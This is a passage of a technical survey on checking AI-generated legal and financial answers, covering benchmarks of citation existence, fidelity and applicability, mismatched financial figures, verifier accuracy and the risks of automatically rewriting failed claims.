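Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, scored existence, fidelity and applicability separately. Seven AI systems wrote research reports on 72 questions of Chinese law, each chosen because a good answer would need many statutes and at least one case. Every citation received a score from 0 to 1 on each test, and the report's Trust score is the average product of the three:

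$$\text{Trust}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_iF_iA_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations, and $E_i$, $F_i$ and $A_i$ are the existence, fidelity and applicability scores of citation $i$. Multiplying them gives a citation to an invented case a score of zero, however well its supposed holding fits the argument. A separate score measures how much legal authority the report supplies, whether or not it uses that authority correctly.

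| System | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Trust | Authority supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui, a legal product | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Deli deep research | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Deli LegalAI, a legal product | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
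| Qwen deep research | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Deli's deep research system averaged above 0.9 on each of the three tests, but the averages multiply to 0.80, so it lost about a fifth of the possible credit. Every system scored lower on applicability than on fidelity, which suggests that the systems were better at describing the law than at choosing law that fitted the point.

The two highest Trust scores are probably too high. For the other five systems, multiplying the three averages gives almost exactly the Trust score. For GPT-5, the product is 0.74 but the Trust score is 0.86, and for Farui, the product is 0.82 but the score is 0.91. This is probably because a report with no citations gets a perfect Trust score of 1, and both systems supplied little legal authority. Li and colleagues handle this in the final score by multiplying Trust by a measure of completeness, which puts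 Farui last by a wide margin.

Better search tools didn't reliably improve a system's citations. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 Plus a search tool for legislation, Trust rose from 0.77 to 0.80. When they added a search tool for cases, case citations across all the reports rose from 4 to 146 and the score for authority supplied rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but Trust fell to 0.74. Cases are harder to use than statutes because the system has to work out which facts and reasoning mattered.

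Li and colleagues then had a model revise those reports using the check results. When they told it only which citations didn't exist, the average existence score rose from 0.91 to almost 1, but fidelity and applicability fell slightly. When they gave it all three sets of results, fidelity rose from 0.92 to 0.97, applicability rose from 0.88 to 0.93, and Trust reached 0.89, compared with 0.81 after the existence check alone. The revised reports supplied somewhat less authority, and their score for it fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

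As with VeriCite, part of this gain may come from using the same verification method for the feedback and the grades. But the existence filter had the same advantage and did not improve fidelity or applicability, so removing invented cases evidently does little to improve the citations to real ones.

### Whether the authority is still good law

These tests do the least to check whether citations are current. LePhantomCite contains no deliberately outdated citations, and LegalCiteTrust has no separate score for currency. Ovcharov defines a test of temporal validity, which scores a citation 1 if the provision was in force on the relevant date and 0 otherwise, but doesn't compute it in either version of the paper. Ovcharov also generated training examples labelled "anachronism", which were supposed to contain laws from the wrong period, but later acknowledged that the program had swapped in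 random articles without checking dates.

The one unexplained citation that Ovcharov's larger graph rejected shows why dates matter. A model had cited article 261 of Ukraine's Labour Code. The number was plausible because the code ends at article 265, but the article appeared in none of the current or historical editions in the legislation register. Articles 262 and 264 were missing too. Ovcharov couldn't tell whether the legislature had repealed all three, in which case the model had cited old law, or whether the register was incomplete or the model had invented the article.

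To check statutes properly, a system would need every past version of each article and the dates each version was in force. It would also have to establish which date matters, since a dispute about a dismissal in 2021 may depend on the law in force that year. For case law, it would need a citator's records of whether a precedent is still good law, which CourtListener does not have. It would then have to read any later decision that overruled the precedent, because a court can overrule one part of an opinion and leave the rest intact.

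An AI tool with access to a citator may not use it properly. LexisNexis owns the citator Shepard's, but its research assistant still based an answer on *Casey* after the Supreme Court had overruled that case.

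## Checking financial figures

Finding a number in the cited place doesn't show that a financial citation is right, because company reports often contain the same number more than once. One test question is how Intel's cumulative return in 2010 compared with that of a Dow Jones index of technology companies. The source table gives 157 for Intel and 191 for the index, so the ratio is 0.82, but it also gives 191 for the index in 2011. If an answer cites the 2011 cell, the ratio is still correct and a program that checks the cell will find 191, even though the citation is for the wrong year.

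The mistake is harmless here only because the index had the same value in both years. An analyst who reused the calculation after one of the figures changed would get a wrong answer.

### Period, entity, unit, category and formula

A cited figure must match the claim's period, entity, unit and accounting category. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White et al., 2026) gives a real example of each kind of mismatch from AI agents that read company filings. Apart from rounding, the agents copied the digits correctly every time.

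| Mismatch | What the agent reported | What the question asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, from a first-quarter report: $7,832 million | The same item at the end of fiscal 2026: $9,227 million |
| Entity | Take-Two shares held by one firm in the Point72 group: 256 | Shares held by the whole group: 2,854,645 |
| Unit | A JPMorgan pay figure of "$0.54 million" | $542, in a column printed in dollars |
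| Accounting category | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year: $4,892 million | All its debt due within a year, including bank loans: $4,955 million |

A calculated figure also needs the right formula. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say how significant one segment of Caterpillar's business was. The agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The correct denominator was the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators, so a check of its inputs and arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

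Small models often make unit and period mistakes. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on SEC filings and classified 944 answers that were confident but wrong. In 57% of them the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, and another 30% gave a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line. A program that checks quotations can't detect either kind of mistake, because the quotation is genuine and contains the reported digits.

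### How often agents attach figures to the wrong account

Zhu and colleagues measured how often newer models make these mistakes. They gave 540 questions to three agents, which searched a fixed collection of 2,163 documents, nearly all of them SEC filings. Each agent retrieved passages, extracted figures, did any calculations and wrote a short report with citations. A program then checked each number in the report in two main ways. The value check tested whether the digits matched the cited source, or whether the arithmetic was correct. The binding check tested whether the number referred to the entity, accounting category, period and unit given in the claim.

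Zhu and colleagues use the term "right number, wrong account" for a claim that passes the value check and fails the binding check. If $V_i$ and $B_i$ are 1 when claim $i$ passes each check and 0 otherwise, the rate over $N$ claims is

$$\text{right number, wrong account}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i(1-B_i)$$

| Model | Passed value check | Passed binding check | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
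| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

These errors made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims, partly because of how they are defined. The value check ignores scale, so a number with a thousandfold unit mistake counts as right. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also counts. When Zhu and colleagues excluded claims that failed only because a correctly calculated result differed from the expected one, the share fell to 54% to 72%.

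The stronger models made few such errors on ordinary financial statements (1.8% of claims for Claude and 0.7% for GPT-6 Astra). Most of the errors involved Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings. Adding up a group's holdings requires knowing which affiliated firms count towards the total. Fewer than half of the claims about group totals passed the binding check, and the agents often reported one firm's holding as the whole group's. For example, Claude reported that Prudential held 23,240,649 shares in Broadcom, but that was the holding of one affiliate, Jennison Associates, and the whole group held 28,526,203.

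The result for groups is uncertain because the test had only nine usable groups, and the agents' search tool often failed to return all the filings they needed. Fixing bugs in the scoring program raised Claude's binding score from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims from the three agents, and the analyst's judgements imply an overall binding score of 88.0%, slightly below the program's 90.6%.

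Comparing answers with the correct values would catch most of these errors, but in 37 of 374 cases the agent had the expected number from the wrong source. For example, one agent was asked about a limit in Apple's 2022 deferred-pay plan and took the 50% limit from the 2024 document. The number matched because the limit was also 50% in 2022, just as the index value was the same in the Intel example.

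### Attribution in longer financial answers

An analyst reading a longer answer needs to see where its figures came from and how they were derived. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 1,008 questions about pairs of companies in the same industry, based on their quarterly reports. A model had to attach up to three things to each clause of its answer: the paragraphs that support it, a short Python program for any calculation, and any relevant financial concepts from a supplied list.

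The eight models tested date from around 2024, and even the best made many errors. When GPT-4o added attributions after writing the answer, it cited 78% of the paragraphs that the experts had cited, but only 49% of its citations were to those paragraphs. Adding them while writing gave similar results. Only 9% of its programs ran when it wrote them after the answer, compared with 26% when it wrote them together with the answer. In a sample of 150 GPT-4o outputs, the most common errors were missing, redundant or invalid evidence (25%), failing code (22%), and mistakes in extracting or calculating numbers (20%).

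Long and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it gave its own answers 13.6 points out of 15, though those answers contained 58% of the numbers in the experts' answers. The judge's total scores correlated well with human raters' scores on 50 examples (0.85), but its scores for whether the evidence supported the claims correlated less well (0.63).

The number comparison is also a rough measure, because a good answer might include different intermediate figures from the expert's. The program also accepted differences of up to 1% and treated numbers as equal if they differed by a factor such as 100 or 1,000, so it would have accepted the JPMorgan figure of $0.54 million in place of $542. Ignoring such factors helps when one answer gives "3 million" and another "3,000 thousand", but a checker should convert both figures to the same unit and then require them to match.

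### FinGround's detection stage

*FinGround* uses different checks for its six types of claim because one general test of support would miss many numerical errors. It first splits the answer into claims and labels each by type. A separate model then pairs each claim with the retrieved evidence.

For a numerical claim such as "total revenue was $42.3 billion", the system extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a table cell that matches all four. For a computational claim such as "gross margin was 62.4%", it chooses the formula from a library of 47 templates, finds revenue and cost of sales in the table, and calculates the margin itself. If the result is 58.1%, the system marks the claim as contradicted. The other possible verdicts are supported and, when the system finds no relevant evidence, unverifiable.

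The recalculated figure may differ from the claimed one by up to 0.5%, to allow for rounding. This rule is too strict for some figures and too loose for others. In one of *FinGround*'s examples, operating income rose from $10.8 billion to $12.1 billion while revenue rose from $49.1 billion to $52.3 billion, so the operating margin improved by 1.14 percentage points. The correctly rounded answer, 1.1, differs from 1.14 by more than 3%, so the rule would reject it. The rule would also accept a $200 million error in a figure of $40 billion. A tolerance of half a percentage point would accept the wrong answer 1.2 as well as 1.1.

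The detector is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. On 1,200 answers to financial questions, 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated, and it caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, which gives an F1 score of 91.4%. GPT-4o scored 95.0%, and the best of the other systems scored 79.1%. The detector's 91.4% measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, but three financial experts also labelled 200 of the examples independently, and the detector scored 90.8% against their labels.

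The detector is weaker on small errors. On 50 claims whose values were off by 5% or less, it caught 71.4%. ExxonMobil's two debt figures differ by 1.3%, so that mistake would fall into this group. More than half of the detector's false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and another 31% involved restated figures, where the evidence contained both the old and new values.

### The same-retrieval comparison and the pilot

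*FinGround* reports that 4.1% of the claims in its final answers across three benchmarks were hallucinated. On FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports, the rate was 3.6% for *FinGround* and 18.6% for GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval. Better retrieval accounts for part of that difference, so in a fairer comparison every system used the passages that *FinGround* had retrieved.

| System, using the same retrieval on FinQA | Hallucinated claims | Correct answers |
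|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| Self-RAG | 13.7% | 73.5% |
| CRAG | 14.9% | 72.1% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

FinGround's rate was 68% lower than GPT-4o's, but it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. VeriCite's verification likewise left correctness almost unchanged.

The 3.6% figure also depends on what judged the claims in the final answers. GPT-4o split all the systems' answers into claims, but the paper doesn't specify what decided which claims were hallucinated. If it was FinGround's own detector, or the GPT-4o model used to train that detector, FinGround had already removed or rewritten most of the claims it would flag.

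Another result makes this more likely. On all three benchmarks, the version of the system that deletes failed claims has the same hallucination rate as the version that rewrites them (3.6%, 3.8% and 4.9%). The two versions produce different text, so fresh judgements of their answers would be unlikely to give identical rates three times. The experts' labels are good evidence that the detector works, but an independent judge still needs to confirm the 3.6% rate.

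In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at one financial firm used the system for 1,847 queries about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated it at least 4 out of 5 for practical use. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, because they could check a cell in seconds. They most valued the system's explanations of how an answer conflicted with its source, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B".

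The analysts reported 27 errors that the system missed. *FinGround* gives the miss rate as 3.8%, but 27 out of 1,847 is 1.5%, so the percentage must have a different denominator. Neither figure includes errors that the analysts also missed. Just over half of the 27 involved calculated figures whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages, so the system could not recalculate them.

### Swapping citations between identical numbers

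The Intel question comes from *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model-based verifier adds anything to a simple number search. GPT-4.1 mini answered 96 FinQA questions twice each, producing 192 traces. Each trace contained the two input figures, a pointer to the source of each, a quotation, and the arithmetic operation for a program to perform.

The result matched the correct answer in 170 traces. In 27 of these, at least one citation pointed to a figure that didn't support the calculation, although the right evidence was elsewhere in the document. A strict check of the quotations and pointers caught all 27, but it also rejected 33 traces with good citations.

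Xu and colleagues then tried a simpler pointer rule, which ignores the quotation and requires only that the number, with the correct sign, appear at the cited location. They compared both rules with Jev, the decision model, which estimated the probability that the cited evidence supported the calculation. This table uses a cut-off of 0.8 for Jev.

| Check | Accepted | Unsupported citations accepted | Right answer and supported citations |
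|---|---|---|---|
| Strict quotation check | 122 | 2 | 117 |
| Pointer rule | 154 | 2 | 141 |
| Jev | 146 | 1 | 142 |

Jev correctly accepted only one more trace than the pointer rule. It correctly accepted two more on one question, where a negative amount in the source had to become positive in the calculation, and one fewer elsewhere. This comparison is uncertain because the support labels came from an assistant's unblinded review, which people have only partly confirmed.

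These traces included few cases in which the same number appeared in two places, so Xu and colleagues created some. They moved one citation in a trace to another cell with an identical number and left everything else unchanged. The pointer rule accepts every such swap because the newly cited cell contains the same number. Jev accepted four of the six swaps that clearly pointed to the wrong figure, including one to the wrong period, which it accepted with a probability near 0.95.

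But some swaps are harmless, and a good verifier should accept them. One company reported buying back 102,400 shares in December 2012. The same number appeared in a second column, for shares bought under its public buyback programme. A note explained that all the purchases belonged to that programme, so either cell supports the claim. Jev withheld two of six such citations.

Jev's input already included the whole table, but repeating the column heading beside the citation changed Jev's verdicts. For the four wrong swaps that changed only the column, the highest probability fell to 0.62, so Jev rejected all of them. It also narrowly rejected two harmless swaps, each with a probability of 0.785.

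A larger test used 36 new pages and a reviewer from outside the team. In 15 cases, the reviewer judged that the original citation supported the calculation and the swapped one did not. Jev accepted the original and withheld the swapped one in eight of these cases, or nine with the column headings. Across all cases, it withheld 25 of the 53 sets of citations that the reviewer considered good, or 24 with the headings. A lower cut-off would accept some of these, but also more bad citations.

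### Recalculating from filed facts

For many figures, a verifier doesn't have to guess what a table cell means. Companies that file with the SEC tag the numbers in their financial statements in a format called XBRL, which records each number's accounting concept, company, period and unit. The 191 for 2010 and the 191 for 2011 would be tagged as separate facts. Filings also include formulas that show how the company adds up its totals.

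Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built a verifier on this data. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and formula it requires. A program finds the filed fact for each figure, matching the concept, period and unit, and takes the value from the filing. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. The program accepts the answer $v$ if it is close enough to the result of applying formula $f$ to the filed values $x_1,\ldots,x_n$:

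$$|f(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-v|\le\tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports. For a percentage with one decimal place, that is 0.05 percentage points. In the operating-margin example, this rule would accept 1.1 and reject 1.2. Neither version of the 0.5% tolerance does both.

Hall and colleagues tested the verifier on answers from six models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. On 600 questions from the XBRLFiling set, it accepted 304 correct answers from Qwen3-30B and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. The XBRLFiling questions were built from formulas in companies' filings, which the verifier also consults, so they suited it. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, which weren't built that way, it left 12 to 34 answers undecided,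 depending on the model.

The verifier also rejected correct answers, sometimes by making the mistakes it was meant to catch. In one case it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with the facts for 2026. The arithmetic check is unreliable when it uses the wrong facts.

### FinVerify's fixed rules

Guan and colleagues added checks to this approach. They began with 190 wrong answers by AI agents in a public dataset and sorted them by the earliest cause of the error.

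| Category | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 76.3% |
| Financial-model fidelity | Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Figures with different units, entities or measures | 4.2% |
| Temporal integrity | Wrong or unavailable period | 1.6% |
| Accounting integrity | Wrong arithmetic or sign | 1.1% |

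Only two of the 190 errors were in the last category, so rerunning the agents' calculations would have caught very few errors. The other shares are approximate, because a single LLM call classified each error and no person checked the labels. The categories also overlap, since a figure from the wrong table could be a source error or a comparability error.

FinVerify has a set of checks for each category. A language model extracts each figure with a quotation, period, unit and entity, and a program discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence. Fixed rules then decide which checks apply and what the verdict is. The system accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. The model can't overrule the verdict but can still influence it by assigning a figure to the wrong period. Guan and colleagues didn't measure how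 often this happens.

An answer about Texas Instruments shows why the formula has to come from an independent source. The answer gave the company's total current assets in fiscal 2025 as $8,946 million. This was the sum of four genuine figures for the right year, so it passed the checks on sources, periods, units and arithmetic. But the company's formula also includes inventory of $4,804 million, which brings the total to $13,750 million. FinVerify used the company's formula and rejected the answer.

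Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge on five sets of answers. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

| Benchmark | Precision if all answers are accepted | LLM judge's precision | FinVerify's precision | Abstentions, judge | Abstentions, FinVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning (357 answers) | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 1 | 67 |
| FinQA (600) | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 24 | 83 |
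| TAT-QA (600) | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 5 | 39 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 0 | 17 |
| XBRLFiling (600) | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 3 | 4 |

FinVerify had higher precision than the judge on four of the five sets, but it abstained on 210 answers in total, compared with 33 for the judge. The judge rejected far more correct answers than FinVerify on every set except the first. On XBRLFiling, the judge rejected 247 correct answers and FinVerify rejected 17. The judge was at a serious disadvantage on that set because it was given only an excerpt with the requested total removed, while FinVerify could look up the filing. A judge with access to the same filings might have done much better.

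FinVerify's checks added little when it had only a passage and a table to work from. On TAT-QA, it rejected four wrong answers and 13 correct ones, and accepted 43 wrong ones. Its decisions were right 90.0% of the time, even though it could abstain on difficult cases, while accepting every answer would have been right 90.9% of the time. On FinQA, its decisions were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for accepting every answer.

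FinVerify improved on the judge's precision most on Agent Finance Reasoning, but the 190 errors used to design its checks came from that set, so new agents may not show the same benefit. FinVerify accepted 90 of the set's 357 answers, and 21 of those were wrong. It accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, so an analyst who relied on it would have to review the other 267 answers by hand to find the remaining 98 correct ones.

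## Rewriting an answer that fails

When a verifier rejects an answer, the system can try to repair it before passing it to a person. Usually the system returns the failed claims to the model with some evidence, and the model rewrites the answer. Some repairs work well, but each rewrite can introduce a new error.

### The regeneration loop

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, described an early version of this loop:

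1. The model answers the question without any documents.
2. A program splits the answer into claims, one per sentence.
3. For each claim, the program searches a collection for the most similar passages.
4. An LLM judges whether the claim contains factual errors, given those passages. A passage that backs the claim becomes its citation.
5. If any claim fails, the model receives the question, its earlier answer, the failed claims and the relevant passages, and writes a new answer.
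6. The new answer goes back to step 2. The cycle ends when every claim passes or when the model has made $T$ rewrites, a limit set in advance to save time and money.

The model rewrites the whole answer in step 5, so it may change claims that passed in the previous round. The verifier therefore has to check every claim again.

Li and colleagues tested the full loop on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark of how well LLMs tell correct answers from hallucinated ones. One question asks which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, and the benchmark pairs the correct answer, Highway 60, with a false one, Highway 70. ChatGPT's accuracy was 63.40% with a plain prompt, 61.35% when it retrieved passages before answering, and 69.45% with the loop. But simply asking the model to reason step by step gave 68.55%, and a difference of 0.9 points on 2,000 questions could easily be due to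 chance.

Step 4 would also need to change for legal or financial work. The judging model is prompted to check whether a claim contains errors, and it may answer from its own knowledge, as the paper acknowledges. A claim could then pass on the basis of that knowledge even though the cited passage doesn't support it.

Rewriting a whole answer to fix one sentence is wasteful. Targeted revision, which changes only the faulty part, goes back to *RARR* (Gao, Pasupat and colleagues, 2022). That system searches for evidence about a finished text, edits whatever conflicts with the evidence, and tries to leave the rest alone. *FinGround* and many other later systems use the same approach.

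### Matching the repair to the fault

A system can repair a failed claim in five main ways. Most of the examples in this table come from the ten-claim answer about a company's business in 2023.

| Repair | Fault it fixes | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | No available source supports it | The forecast of further growth | Losing a part that was true |
| Change the citation | The claim is right, but its citation is wrong or missing | The fall in debt, which passage 6 supports | Attaching a source that only looks relevant |
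| Rewrite the span | One detail conflicts with the passage or goes beyond it | The 25% growth rate, which passage 4 doesn't contain | Adding a new error |
| Rewrite the whole answer | Several claims fail, or one mistake affects the rest | A wrong starting year that spoils every comparison | Damaging claims that had passed |
| Search again | The retrieved passages lack the evidence | The 2022 revenue needed to check the growth rate | Finding a similar figure for the wrong year or company |

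The verifier's first verdict often isn't enough to choose between these fixes. The forecast and the fall in debt both fail for lack of a citation, but the forecast needs deleting and the fall in debt needs a source. To tell which fix applies, the system has to compare each claim with all the retrieved passages, and perhaps search for more. It makes sense to try a new citation first, since that leaves the text unchanged, and to delete a claim only after a search has failed.

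*Doctor-RAG* (2026) applies this idea to systems that answer in many steps. If the evidence is sufficient and only the format is wrong, it rewrites only the final answer. If the reasoning is wrong, it keeps the steps before the first mistake and reasons again from there, without a new search. The agent that divided Caterpillar's segment revenue by the wrong total needed this second repair, because it had already retrieved the right total.

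### Deleting, copying or rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways of repairing the same 916 answers. The answers came from RAGTruth, whose human annotators had marked the unsupported text. A detector had flagged all 916 as containing unsupported text, and a verifier then rejected 3,014 of their 7,926 claims.

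The first version of the system deleted every rejected claim. The second tried to replace each one with the closest fragment of the source. The third asked a small model to rewrite the claim, and tried the source fragment if the rewrite failed. Each replacement had to pass verification too, and contain no number, date or name that was not in the source. If nothing passed, the system deleted the claim.

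One rejected claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Copying from the source also worked here, but it failed badly on a restaurant review. The system replaced a claim about the restaurant's classy ambience with a sentence describing the menu as "too scattered and overwhelming", which was faithful to the source but unrelated to the original point.

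These results come from two LLM judges, Qwen and Llama. The Llama figures are the fairer test because the Qwen judge was the same model as the verifier.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers with unsupported text (Qwen) | Answers with unsupported text (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Copy from the source | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

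Deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported text, partly because a shorter answer gives a judge less to fault. The difference between copying and rewriting, as judged by Llama, was small enough to be chance. A third judge ranked the repairs in the same order but found unsupported text in at least 95% of the answers after every repair. The judges were also much too strict. Before any repair, Llama found unsupported text in 78% of the answers that the human annotators considered clean.

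The verifier had the same problem. Where its verdicts could be compared with the human annotations, the annotators had marked nothing in about 60% of the claims it rejected. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers, and the version that deletes claims removed an average of 2.7 from each clean answer it edited. Rewriting a claim is less drastic than deleting it, but can still make a correct claim worse.

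The rewriting version deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 rejected claims, more than half. It successfully rewrote 913 and replaced the other 459 with source text. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete or useful, so the experiment can't show which version readers would prefer.

### FinGround's rewriting stage

*FinGround* first finds the words in the answer that correspond to a failed claim. It searches again if necessary, writes a replacement from the evidence, and cites a paragraph or table cell. In one example, the system changed an answer's figure for Apple's gross margin from 42.3% to 45.2% and cited the table, row and column. If the evidence includes both an original and a restated figure, the system uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict.

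In an evaluation of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the evidence and 4.1% contained a new error. The remaining 2.7% presumably kept their original fault. Most of the new errors were in claims that required several steps of reasoning from a table. For example, one answer gave the improvement in an operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. The rewrite gave 1.2 points, but the correct figure was 1.1.

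A program should do such calculations, rather than the rewriting model. When the researchers used RARR's method without distinguishing between types of claim, it introduced new errors into 34% of the computational claims it rewrote.

Answers were more useful when *FinGround* rewrote failed claims instead of deleting them. It answered 75.1% of FinQA questions correctly with rewriting and 70.2% with deletion alone. On FinanceBench, the figures were 67.9% and 58.4%. The system still offers deletion as an option for high-stakes regulatory work, where a missing claim may be safer than a newly written one.

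The risk of a new error grows with the number of rewrites. If each has a 4.1% chance of introducing one, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one new error in three rewrites is

$$1-(1-0.041)^3=1-0.959^3\approx 11.8\%$$

The measured rates were close to what this formula predicts.

| Claims rewritten | Share of repaired answers | Predicted chance of a new error | Measured rate |
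|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 11.8% for three, higher for more | 14.3% |

Errors may not be independent in practice. If the model misreads a table once and bases three claims on that misreading, all three will be wrong. This makes an answer less likely to have any new errors than the formula predicts, but an answer that does have them will have more new errors than predicted.

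When three or more claims in an answer fail, *FinGround* rewrites the whole answer. This lowered the rate of new errors from 14.3% to 8.6%. But only about 30 answers had that many failed claims, so the improvement amounts to roughly two answers and could be due to chance.

A second check could catch some of the new errors. *VERGE* (Hooman et al., 2026) describes a system that finds symptoms in clinical notes and sends changed labels back to its verifier for up to five rounds. If the system changes a label to "yes", it must quote the note in support, or the label becomes "no". A financial system could likewise require a matching table cell for every rewritten figure.

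### New evidence and empty checks

A model may repeat its answer if it learns nothing new between attempts. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested this with small artificial puzzles. Qwen3-32B received a table of five candidates and had to decide whether exactly one of them met a stated rule. One relevant entry was missing. The model was told to treat the entry as unknown and could look up its value. In 33 of 512 responses, the model named a candidate without sufficient evidence.

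For each of those 33 claims, Bronder returned to the point where the model had made it and continued the conversation in three ways. The three replies from the lookup tool had the same format and length, and differed by a single character.

| Reply from the lookup | Claims withdrawn | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | 33 | 0 |
| No information | 0 | 33 |
| Evidence for the claim | 0 | 33 |

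Another turn therefore did not help without new evidence. This matters for legal databases with gaps, such as CourtListener, where a lookup may return nothing. If the model keeps its claim after an empty result, the citation will stay in the answer as if it had been verified. A fixed rule that marks the claim as unverified would be safer than letting the model decide.

An unsupported claim can also be true by luck. In an earlier experiment, Bronder had a program request the missing evidence whenever the model made an unsupported claim, which happened in 21 of 64 cases. Ten of those answers were wrong, and all ten were corrected. The other 11 had been right by luck and stayed the same, but now had evidence behind them.

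The puzzles were much simpler than legal research, and only one model produced any claims to repair. A version of Gemma 4 used the lookup in all 512 of its responses. Bronder also tested only whether the model would withdraw a claim, not whether evidence would persuade it to make a claim it had wrongly avoided.

Specific feedback also seems to help with financial figures. Hall and colleagues took answers that their VeriFin verifier had correctly rejected and asked the models to try again. Each model received only a general request to revise the calculation in one condition, and also received details of the conflict in the other, such as the filed values, the formula, and whether the answer was too high or too low. The table shows how often the new answer was correct and passed the verifier on XBRLFiling, the set of questions built from companies' own formulas.

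| Model | General request, one attempt | Specific feedback, one attempt | Specific feedback, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1% | 40.5% | 55.6% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 26.1% | 57.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.5% | 46.3% | 47.7% |

On FinanceBench, the general request repaired none of the failed answers, while up to three attempts with specific feedback repaired between 9.1% and 50.0% of them, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because each condition used a different set of failed answers, and Hall and colleagues present the results only as exploratory. The models' task was also easy in some cases, because a verifier that has the right values and formula has already calculated the right answer, which a program could insert without asking the model to try again.

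Fuller feedback also produced better revisions in the LegalCiteTrust experiment on Chinese legal reports.

### Searching again in financial reports

Many failed answers can't be repaired from the passages the system already has. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) describes a system that searches again each time its verifier rejects an answer. The verifier checks that the evidence is sufficient, the arithmetic is right, and the passages agree. For each new search, the system writes more specific questions and skips passages it has already retrieved.

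One question was about the percentage change in a company's provision for income taxes between 2018 and 2019. The first search found $142 million for 2019 in the income statement, but took the 2018 figure of $128 million from a note that used a different accounting treatment. This gave an increase of 10.94%. The verifier detected that the figures came from different contexts, so the system searched for the 2018 provision "as reported in the consolidated income statement". It found $135 million, which gave the correct answer, 5.19%.

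Shu and colleagues tested the system on 1,147 FinQA questions with up to three rounds of searching. The percentages of accepted and rejected answers are out of all the questions.

| Round | Accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4% | 81.3% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 68.3% | 2.4% |

After further searching, 38.7% of the questions rejected in the first round had a corrected answer. The answers accepted in later rounds were less accurate, probably because the questions were harder. Each extra round also creates another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer, and it caught only 58.4% of the wrong answers.

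About a quarter of the rejected answers were correct. Rejecting them did little harm because the system usually gave the same answer again in the next round, and Shu and colleagues put the loss at 0.7 percentage points. Missing evidence was the most common reason for rejection (52%), followed by inconsistent numbers (31%) and contradictions between passages (17%).

Overall accuracy was 71.5% with a limit of one round, 75.3% with two and 76.8% with three. Allowing four or five rounds made almost no further difference. The average number of model calls per question rose from 2.0 with one round to 5.8 with three.

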